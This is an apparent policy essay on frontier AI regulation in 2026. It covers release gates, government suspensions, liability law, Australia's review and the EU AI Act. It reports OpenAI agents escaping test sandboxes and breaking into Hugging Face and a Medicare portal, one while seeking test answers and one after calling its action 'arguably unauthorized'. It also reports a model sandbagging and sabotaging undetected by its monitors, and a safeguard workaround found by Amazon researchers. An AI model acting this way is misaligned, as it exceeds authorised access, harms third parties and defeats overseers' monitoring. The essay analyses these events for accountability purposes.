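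Several partners also stood to gain commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Google and Microsoft sell both security and cloud computing. Their smaller competitors did not have access to the best tool available. Anthropic would reply that billions of people rely on these companies' software, so fixing it protects far more than the companies' own customers. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which left little time to organise a fairer selection of partners.

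That justifies choosing organisations that maintain widely used software, but it is a weaker reason for letting a security company improve the products it sells. Anthropic could have asked a neutral board to choose, as researchers had proposed in 2021, or accepted applications from the start. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites security teams and life scientists to apply through verification programmes, though it still does the vetting itself. The list price has also fallen by about two-thirds.

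### A voluntary order from the White House

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that did not require developers to do anything before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) says federal agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary system for developers to work with the government before a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing or approval requirement.

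The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to develop tests of a model's hacking ability and decide how capable it must be to count as a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the testing process would be classified. Secrecy makes it harder for foreign governments to learn what American officials consider dangerous, and for developers to train a model to the test. It also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

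A participating developer would give the government up to 30 days with the model before other trusted partners received it. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider the extra month in their release schedules and suggested that the voluntary system could become the basis for firmer oversight. Ten days later, the government took much firmer action under a different law.

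### Nearly three weeks offline

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to everybody, with safeguards meant to block access to its most dangerous abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model.

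A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of this kind. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable's seem to have been strong partly because Anthropic deliberately made them imprecise, setting them to refuse many harmless requests. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had also taken part in thousands of hours of testing, and none of the testers had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities in general.

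Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report had reached the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

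The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. The administration said that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. If so, taking Fable offline deprived attackers of very little. But Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, and officials may have worried more about what someone might discover next than about this one finding.

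The department's legal grounds were also doubtful. It relied on a 2018 law on exports of important new technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled export. The department had also held in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote computer was not an export if no technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

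Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed it or needed to. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could therefore impose the order on his own authority.

He restored access in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to be released to a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation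 (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see why the department needed to shut the model down.

The episode showed that a government can stop a frontier model within hours of deciding to. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits just as abruptly, but it also has milder powers, whereas the Commerce Department used an export law in a way that affected every customer. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a fair and transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

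Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a failure of safeguards must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique for getting around safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find out about. The scale would measure the drafters' own failures, so a government should check it before relying on it. Scoring a technique by what it adds to existing tools also repeats the reasoning OpenAI used in 2019, and it means the same failure will receive a lower score as the models on the market improve.

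### A customer list for GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 to offer the model only to government-approved partners. It was the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. The request came less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so at least one competitor was catching up faster than the six to twelve months Anthropic had estimated.

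OpenAI complied on 26 June. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received access. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted names and the government responded to them.

OpenAI's own framework would not have required this. Sol, the strongest version of the model, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, so the company placed it below the Critical level. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 hours of processor time looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, and it planned two more weeks of human testing. CAISI then evaluated the model itself, with OpenAI sending technical staff to Washington for the evaluation, and the company launched the model more widely in July. Quartz (2026) observes that a government-curated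 list of customers went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

The process had no published criteria and no appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. An official could use such a system to favour one company or punish another, and the disadvantaged company would have no rule to cite in court. OpenAI complied but shared some of these doubts. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* warns that government access of this kind should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders.

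The government's defenders can reasonably argue, at least for the summer of 2026, that the model was ready before the agencies had finished the system Trump had ordered. A restriction of a couple of weeks did much less harm than a mistaken release might have, and it was shorter than the 30 days in the order. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline, so refusing would have been risky.

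Haste also cannot excuse vague criteria indefinitely. The term "Mythos-like" compares one company's product with another's, and a third developer cannot tell from it what to expect. The government could publish the abilities that trigger a review, the maximum length of the review, the grounds for rejecting a customer and a way to appeal, while keeping the test questions secret. Mayer Brown suggests the department could write the technical limits into a published export control, which would at least apply equally to every developer.

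### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, a threshold OpenAI had set itself. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI could release the model despite its Critical rating. It strengthened its safeguards and gave users different levels of access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and that only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. This resembles the division between Fable and Mythos. Tiered access lets a developer sell a model for ordinary work while it remains dangerous in one field, but the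 public's safety then depends on the public version's filter.

OpenAI also required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before its own employees could use it (internal deployment). The company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored everything it did. Mistakes inside a company can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI had learned in July when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

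Most of the evidence OpenAI published for the release was favourable. Astra was harder to trick than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own work, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. Astra was also better at staying within what users had authorised.

The results on monitoring Astra's reasoning make the other results harder to interpret. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other systems to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to avoid detection, and it deserves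 credit for publishing them.

They still matter for capability thresholds, because a threshold works only if testing reveals what the model can do. In cybersecurity, a hidden ability would have changed little, since OpenAI had already given Astra the highest rating. The danger is greater in fields where a developer relaxes its precautions because it has rated a model below a threshold.

### When the developer marks its own work

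On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, although OpenAI had reported progress in this area with GPT-6 Astra less than a month before.

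At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The January date in the headline of Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* is for the start of this phase, not for the model's release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. The company had raised the standards it must meet before training, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

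Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had an interest in faster growth.

These decisions are the best evidence for letting developers judge their own models. Developers' staff know the systems better than anyone else, can test a model during training and can stop a release without waiting for a court. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted a commercial cost. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is particularly persuasive because OpenAI acted on a specific bad result, when a less scrupulous company might have repeated the test until the model passed.

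However, outsiders can see which releases a company cancels and cannot see which others it should have cancelled. Both companies were under heavy public pressure by the autumn, so their restraint may not be a good guide to how they would behave in a year with less pressure. Anthropic's delay also fits the policy it had adopted in February. Amodei described the leading American developers as often only a few months apart, and American models as generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice but probably not enough to lose the lead.

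Outside testing helps only if someone can act on the results. CAISI and Britain's institute tested Fable before or after its release, but neither had the legal power to stop it. In November, Amodei went beyond voluntary restraint and called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. He also wanted regulators to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. The request is surprising because his company dislikes waiting for approval as much as any other, and it makes the objection to companies judging their own models hard to dismiss.

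### Releases that nobody can take back

Every gate of 2026 depended on the model staying on computers that the developer controlled or could cut off. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening because customers used it over the internet and had no copy. OpenAI published the weights of each version of GPT-2, so after each release it could decide only whether to publish the next.

A staged release can fail if the model's weights leak before the developer is ready to publish them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. A developer that wants to learn from a limited release therefore has to guard the weights as carefully as if it never intended to publish them.

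Published weights also limit what the gates at other companies can achieve. Anthropic warned in June that other developers might release models as capable as Mythos without safeguards against misuse. Kimi K2.7, one of the weaker models that reproduced the disputed result from Fable, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which routinely publishes its weights. The American government can order Anthropic to cut off its customers, but such an order has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

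There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, which addresses the main complaint about GPT-2. Small companies get the same tool as large ones, and people can adapt it for languages that commercial developers neglect. Users don't need to be on a list of trusted partners, and officials can't take the model away from a hospital that relies on it.

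For a model of modest ability, those benefits can easily outweigh the risk, as they probably did with GPT-2. The case is much weaker for a model that can break into well-protected systems on its own. A delay still has some value, because defenders can use the time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. But a developer needs stronger evidence to release a model for download than to offer it as a hosted service, because it cannot add a better filter later. That evidence also has to cover how people could modify the model after downloading it. The Middlebury team's work on GPT-2 was a small version of the right test, because it measured both what the model would write as released and what extremists could get from it by retraining it.

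## The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches: accountability for systems still under test

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Three weeks later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was still training or testing these agents. No customer was using them, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone, so it is hard to say who should be held accountable for what they did.

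### What the agents reached

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took some private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging system. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers were already using, copied private test data into a public collection.

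The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI, most of them had already found the answers elsewhere, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July and added a week later that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

The Medicare agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, says that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held totals rather than patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

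Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the later timeline.

Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of tests. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations.

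### From breach to disclosure

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in that breach within days, but took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The Medicare dates below are in Australian time, which is why most newspapers put that breach on 18 June.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents' part | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
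| OpenAI tells the victim | 21 July (10 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public learns of OpenAI's part | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

Much of the difference comes from who was watching. Hugging Face's own staff caught the intruders and announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

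Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened in June. OpenAI found it only because the July attack on Hugging Face prompted a search through what the company called "billions" of past training and test runs. Without that attack, the Australian government might never have learned of the breach.

OpenAI took another 29 days to report the breach after recording it internally. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The government added its own delay, as the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

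Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, after the company's security team logged the breach but before the company reported it. Altman may not have known about it, since what a security team knows doesn't always reach the people who talk to governments.

TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. A similar deadline for the developer, counted from 12 August, would have brought a warning 26 days sooner. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that.

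On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, more than twice as long as OpenAI's. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the Medicare breach in June, which OpenAI had by then known about for two weeks. Letting the company under investigation choose the dates makes an independent investigation much less useful.

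### Why release gates did not help

The gates described so far for frontier models control public release, so they did not apply to the model that led the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the gap even more clearly. In June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the model to government-approved customers. The request covered outside users, but within weeks OpenAI's own copies, with their refusals reduced, took part in an attack on another company.

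OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers development only for models rated Critical, a rating the company first gave in September. A developer learns how dangerous a model is by testing it, and its full hacking ability can only be tested with the safeguards off. The rule requiring precautions therefore takes effect after the riskiest part of the work.

Biologists handled the same difficulty better with recombinant DNA. NIH required the strongest precautions for a mixture of unknown DNA fragments, because any of them might be dangerous. California likewise requires a permit before a company's first test car goes onto a public road. By analogy, a developer running a cyber test would have to assume that the model might be able to escape, and contain the test accordingly.

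No regulator could approve billions of runs one at a time, and slow approval would delay the discovery of dangerous abilities. A regulator could instead inspect and license the places where the runs happen, as biosafety officials do with laboratories. Australia had no such system in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* quotes Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying the country had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted evaluators to examine how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. Even this closer examination would have caught the Medicare agent only if someone had read the record promptly.

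### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying moral problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker is responsible for faults and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour through experience, so neither can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, and that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

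Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no malicious intent and were simply trying to complete a task. OpenAI's August account quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. That reasoning was in OpenAI's records, which weakens the claim that nobody could have seen what was happening. It doesn't make the agent a wrongdoer, since the agent cannot pay compensation or be deterred by a criminal sentence.

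The usual reply to Matthias is that choosing to run an unpredictable system is itself a reason to hold someone responsible. We blame a drunk driver for deciding to drive, even though he has little control over his car at the moment of the crash. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that no feature of the machine determines the answer.

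I think this would be a good reply to one inventor with one machine, but it is harder to apply to a large company.

The reply assumes that whoever took the risk knew about it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months beforehand. OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. They fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume, and the attack followed within days.

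So OpenAI had the knowledge, but the people making the decision lacked it because of how the company passed on information. The law already has ways to address this. Australia's Criminal Code, for instance, lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its culture tolerated or encouraged the offence. This is fairer than blaming one engineer, which would create another moral crumple zone.

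The reply also leaves open how much responsibility the choice carries. The decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards led to a minor loss at Medicare, but it might have led to a serious one elsewhere. Although the decision seems morally the same in both cases, a court has to treat them very differently because it bases compensation on the damage.

### Who would pay for the Medicare breach

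To succeed in a negligence claim, Services Australia, which runs Medicare, would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused it a loss. Lack of intent would be no defence. The agency could point to the warning in late May, three weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, though some came too late to be relevant to the Medicare breach.

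The agency's best argument would probably be that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI had a reason to remove them from a hacking test, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent looking up health spending. OpenAI could answer that the May warning concerned different experiments, and that the portal was an old system with a flaw that any intruder might have used. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government told its departments to urgently review outdated systems after the breach. A judge who thought the agency careless could reduce the damages it receives.

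Even if a negligence claim succeeded on every point about OpenAI's conduct, the damages would be small. The agency spent staff time investigating and repairing the portal, but it lost no money to theft and had no injured patients to compensate. Courts are also wary of awarding damages for purely financial loss.

Under strict liability, Services Australia would need to prove only that OpenAI's agent caused the loss, not that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. This would help a claimant who cannot inspect those precautions, and it would also affect how many risks a developer takes. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care with each run does not pay for the accidents that still happen. If one run in 100 million goes wrong despite that care, a billion runs will produce about ten accidents, and the victims will bear the cost. Strict liability would put that cost on the developer,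 which decides how many runs to start.

In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court of Australia ended strict liability for dangerous things escaping from land and brought such cases under the law of negligence. But it also held that someone who brings a dangerous activity onto their premises cannot pass the duty of care to a contractor. If a court extended that principle to AI, a developer could not escape liability for a badly configured test by showing that it had hired a competent firm to run the test. This extension is uncertain because the case concerned a warehouse fire.

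Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay a claim, so it has to accompany a liability rule rather than replace one. OpenAI could have paid for the Medicare breach many times over without insurance. Insurance would matter more for a small developer, or for a disaster larger than any company's assets. An insurer might also demand better monitoring before selling a policy, and would charge more to a developer that had gone 54 days without noticing a breach.

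Insurers would struggle to set the price, though. Suppose an insurer has sold a thousand one-year policies to AI developers and paid a single claim. If claims occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the claim rate runs from about one in 40,000 policies to one in 180. An insurer that assumed a rate of one in a thousand could be charging about forty times too much, or less than a fifth of what it needs. The calculation also assumes that this year's models behave like last year's. Australia's cyber-insurance market is also small, with premiums that have never exceeded $73 million in a quarter, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*.

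Strict liability fits these facts best, because OpenAI built the agent, ran it and held nearly all the evidence. But none of the three approaches would have made the company pay much for the Medicare breach, because compensation is based on the harm actually done, and this breach mattered mostly as a warning of what could happen next time.

### The development-risk defence

The European Union's product liability directive of 1985 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it allows a development-risk defence. A producer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation. Australian consumer law contains a similar defence.

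In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge the producer could have had access to, whatever its own staff knew. Judges have disagreed about dangers that are known in general but undetectable in a particular item. A Dutch court accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV, because the available test could not reveal the infection. Two years later an English judge rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C, reasoning that once the danger was known, the producer bore the risk of supplying the blood.

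AI developers are in a similar position to the blood banks. People in the field know that models sometimes cheat on tests, and OpenAI's account of the breach cites examples from a decade ago, but nobody can predict which model will cheat or how. The English approach would deny developers the defence for any known kind of misbehaviour, while the Dutch approach might excuse much of it.

The choice matters most while a system is immature, because the developer can then plausibly claim that many serious faults were undiscoverable. That claim becomes harder to make as experience accumulates. The defence therefore protects producers most when the public knows least, and the first people hurt bear the losses that reveal a fault, although everyone after them benefits from its discovery.

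Supporters of the defence reply that a company cannot price or insure against a danger nobody knows about, and may abandon a useful product instead. The fall in medical implant patents after a change in liability supports this somewhat. But a British royal commission warned in 1978 that the defence could leave the victims of another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, without compensation. The commission's argument is the stronger one for frontier AI. The developer chooses when to release a model and can spread the cost of accidents over millions of customers, which an injured person cannot do. Few people outside the leading companies can study their models closely, so if a developer doesn't look for a defect, others may be unable to discover it.

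The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A judge may order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

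The directive keeps the development-risk defence but narrows it. A manufacturer must now also take account of knowledge that emerges while the product remains under its control, including any period when it can still supply updates. A developer that offers a model over the internet would have to keep up with new research for as long as the service lasts. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, and may exclude it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

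Even so, the directive would not have helped if the Medicare agent had broken into a European health agency instead. Only individuals can claim under it, and they cannot claim for data used professionally. OpenAI would also have had a separate defence, because it had not put the agent on the market. The agency would have had to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make such claims against AI companies easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

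### Pauses and inquiries

The quickest consequences came from OpenAI itself, which locked away the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused nearly all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Whichever incidents prompted the pause, OpenAI decided what to stop and said it would resume when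 it was confident in its new safeguards. A pause on those terms is a real burden on a company, but it gives the victims of the last breach no say in when the work resumes.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in September. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for it. A senator can demand documents and embarrass a company but cannot find it liable. The commission can bring a case, but its powers are better suited to misleading claims to consumers than to a break-in at another business.

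### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government ordered a "Rapid Review" and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It did not publish the findings, so the public knows what the review recommended but not what it found. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security as the reason. Services Australia helped conduct the review, although it had run the vulnerable portal and overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half.

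The recommendations are weaker than ministers made them sound. The text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting by AI companies, but CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes Albanese as saying that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". The government has separately promised to legislate for compulsory reports as part of a wider plan that includes a new regulator. The companies may not resist much, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome such a duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

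Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains the existing "limited use" model, which restricts how the authorities can use information against the company that volunteered it. Companies with no protection have a reason to investigate slowly, but too much protection could let a company make a reckless decision harder to punish by reporting it. Protecting the report while leaving investigators free to find the same facts elsewhere would avoid most of that danger.

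The most ambitious idea is a new crime, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, told reporters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But human hackers usually know what they are doing, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter the portal. A crime of failing to prevent harm would not require prosecutors to prove intent.

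Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials. In bribery cases, though, an employee or agent has committed the underlying crime. An AI model cannot commit one, because most crimes require a guilty mind. Parliament would have to define harmful conduct by a model without relying on intent, and precisely enough that a developer could tell which accidents might lead to prosecution.

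No court has ruled on whether OpenAI took reasonable care in either case or broke Australia's computer crime laws, which generally require a person to know that the access was unauthorised. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but that is a reporter's summary and has no legal force. The same article says the federal police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Australian government, as the victim, could have reported it.

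## The EU AI Act: a law written while its subject changed

When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had no law aimed at AI models, but the European Union did. The EU had been working on its AI Act since April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators had to rewrite part of the Act before passing it, then amended it before its main duties took effect.

### Rules based on use

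The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the first draft. It sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them for, with stricter rules where a mistake could do more damage. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the four levels of risk in the Act as it now stands:

| Level | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | Social scoring; mass scraping of photographs for face recognition |
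| High | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | CV screening; credit scoring; safety components of medical devices |
| Limited | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots |
| Minimal | No new duties | Spam filters |

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the maker itself checks before sale that the system meets these requirements.

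Sorting AI systems by use spared legislators from having to predict which technical methods would succeed. A recruitment program can discriminate whether it runs on a simple formula or a neural network, so the same rule can cover both. But the scheme depended on every product having a purpose its maker could name. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that someone repurposes for mental health advice. The new use is much riskier, even if the software is unchanged.

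The Commission had some warning of this. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to outside developers since mid-2020, and people were already using it for many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 draft still had no separate rules for such models.

### What ChatGPT changed

A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agree on a text. The governments were already discussing general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The position they adopted six days later left most of the details for the Commission to settle.

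Currie and colleagues report that the EU then sped up its negotiations to deal with foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. They also write that the release of generative AI "spurred" the Act itself, but the Act had already been proposed by then. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because France and Germany had young AI companies they hoped would compete with American ones. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

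The compromise added rules for general-purpose models that apply however customers use the models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the basic duties. A developer must prepare technical documents, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a model with "systemic risk", one that could cause large-scale harm, must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

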